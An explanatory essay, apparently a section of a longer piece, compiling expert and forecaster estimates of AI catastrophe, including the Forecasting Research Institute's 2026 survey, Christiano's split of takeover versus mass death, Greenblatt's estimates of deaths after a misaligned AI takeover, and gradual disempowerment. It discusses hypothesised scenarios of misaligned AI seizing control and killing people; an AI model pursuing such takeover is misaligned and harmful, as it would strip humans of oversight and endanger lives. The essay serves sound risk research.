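The newest figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered for two versions of the world. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

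| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters estimated that rapid AI progress makes mass death about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. They wrote that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warning shots, leading to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

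These estimates give the strongest support to the view that slowness helps. But AI in the slow 2030 scenario is weaker as well as slower, so the lower risk could come from either difference. The comparison also covers only the likelihood of a catastrophe, not its severity.

The definition excludes almost all slow catastrophes. If 1.5% of the remaining population died each year from the effects of AI taking over farmland and power supplies, about 7% would die in any five years, which is below the threshold. After forty years, 45% would be dead, but this would not count as a catastrophe under the forecasters' definition.

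Experts gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave a median of 70%. By these estimates, a limited accident is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, even with rapid progress. This is good evidence that experts expect AI harms to vary widely in size, though it is only weak evidence about a decline that isn't a single event.

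One question in the same survey does cover a partial loss of political influence. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Citizens of those countries would lose much of their political influence, while people elsewhere would keep theirs. The forecasters weren't asked whether the democracies would recover.

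*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) hints at why experts may underrate slow harms. It asked 272 experts which three areas of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24, but 20th when specialists rated the severity of risks in their own fields. The study suggests that the severity ratings may miss some of what worries people. For overreliance, that could include where it leads after 2030.

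### Individuals who separate the questions

Paul Christiano's 2023 figures are unusually useful because he kept takeover, mass death and an irreversibly damaged future apart. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists them, and they fit together as follows:

| Outcome | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | – | 9% |
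| Future irreversibly damaged in another way | – | 15% | 15% |
| All irreversible damage | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The last kind of damage could be a permanent dystopia or an unwise, irreversible commitment. On these figures, most people survive in more than half of the futures that go irreversibly wrong. A survey that counted only deaths would miss all of those futures. None of the rows covers a loss that people later undo.

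Christiano also divided takeover by timing. He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over before human mental work is basically obsolete. He gave another 7% chance to a later takeover, after those systems have built smarter ones. The later scenario gives people more time but still ends in a takeover.

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research start from the assumption that misaligned AI systems have taken over. His estimates, mentioned earlier, are that half of humanity would die on average and that extinction has a 25% chance. It follows that about a third of people would die, on average, in the takeovers that don't cause extinction:

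0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% ≈ 50%.

His figure includes any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, even a slow one. He also thinks that raising the expected death toll from 25% to 90% shouldn't much change what people do about the risk. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, since most of the future's resources would be lost either way.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes also measured severity by lives lost, but thought intermediate outcomes were much less likely than Greenblatt did. This reader gave a 29% chance that superintelligence would leave humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny, powerless remnant, and a 63% chance that it would kill less than 1% of people, which left 8% for everything in between.

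David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the highest of these estimates, putting the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. The interview summary defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. This is broader than existential catastrophe, because humanity could lose much of what it values and still keep a good deal of it.

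Duvenaud thinks people might live in luxury for a long time before they have to compete with machines for land or energy. But he admitted that he couldn't conclusively rule out humans collecting a small share of the wealth forever, which could keep everyone rich. His account therefore leaves the severity more open than a reader might infer from "70–80% doom".

Another researcher behind the work on gradual disempowerment, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. The researcher says this could happen quite quickly or more gradually, and gives a single estimate covering both speeds.

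### The question nobody has asked well

None of these surveys covers how likely it is that a slow loss of control would stop and that people would then reverse it. The closest estimate comes from an entry to a 2023 essay contest about AI risk. The entrants gave a 9.1% chance of a catastrophe through loss of control if human-level AI arrives by 2070, split into 5.7% unrecoverable and 3.3% recoverable. On their figures, people could recover from more than a third of such catastrophes. But the total covers both fast and slow takeoffs, and the numbers were the entrants' own guesses. They later said they should have spoken to at least a few researchers.

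A Forecasting Research Institute project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 included questions about AI taking over administrative power and about an inadequate response to an AI catastrophe. These questions were meant to find early signs of a larger disaster, so they didn't cover whether people would recover from a partial loss.

In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. This kind of correction would show that a government could still act, but not that acting had restored anyone's influence.

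Part of the difficulty is deciding what to ask. The 2023 study aimed for a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Toby Ord's, but found no satisfactory test for an "unrecoverable dystopia", so it used extinction and economic collapse instead. Greenblatt objected that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover, because the economy would probably boom and some humans would survive. He suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to.

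A better survey could describe to one group of experts a world in which, after twenty years of delegation, AI systems make most of the important decisions in the largest economies. The experts would estimate the chance that human influence stops falling, and then the chance that people regain, within fifty years, most of the influence they lost. A second, randomly chosen group would answer the same questions about a world that reached the same point in a month. If experts believe that slow losses are more likely to stay partial, the first group's estimates should be higher.
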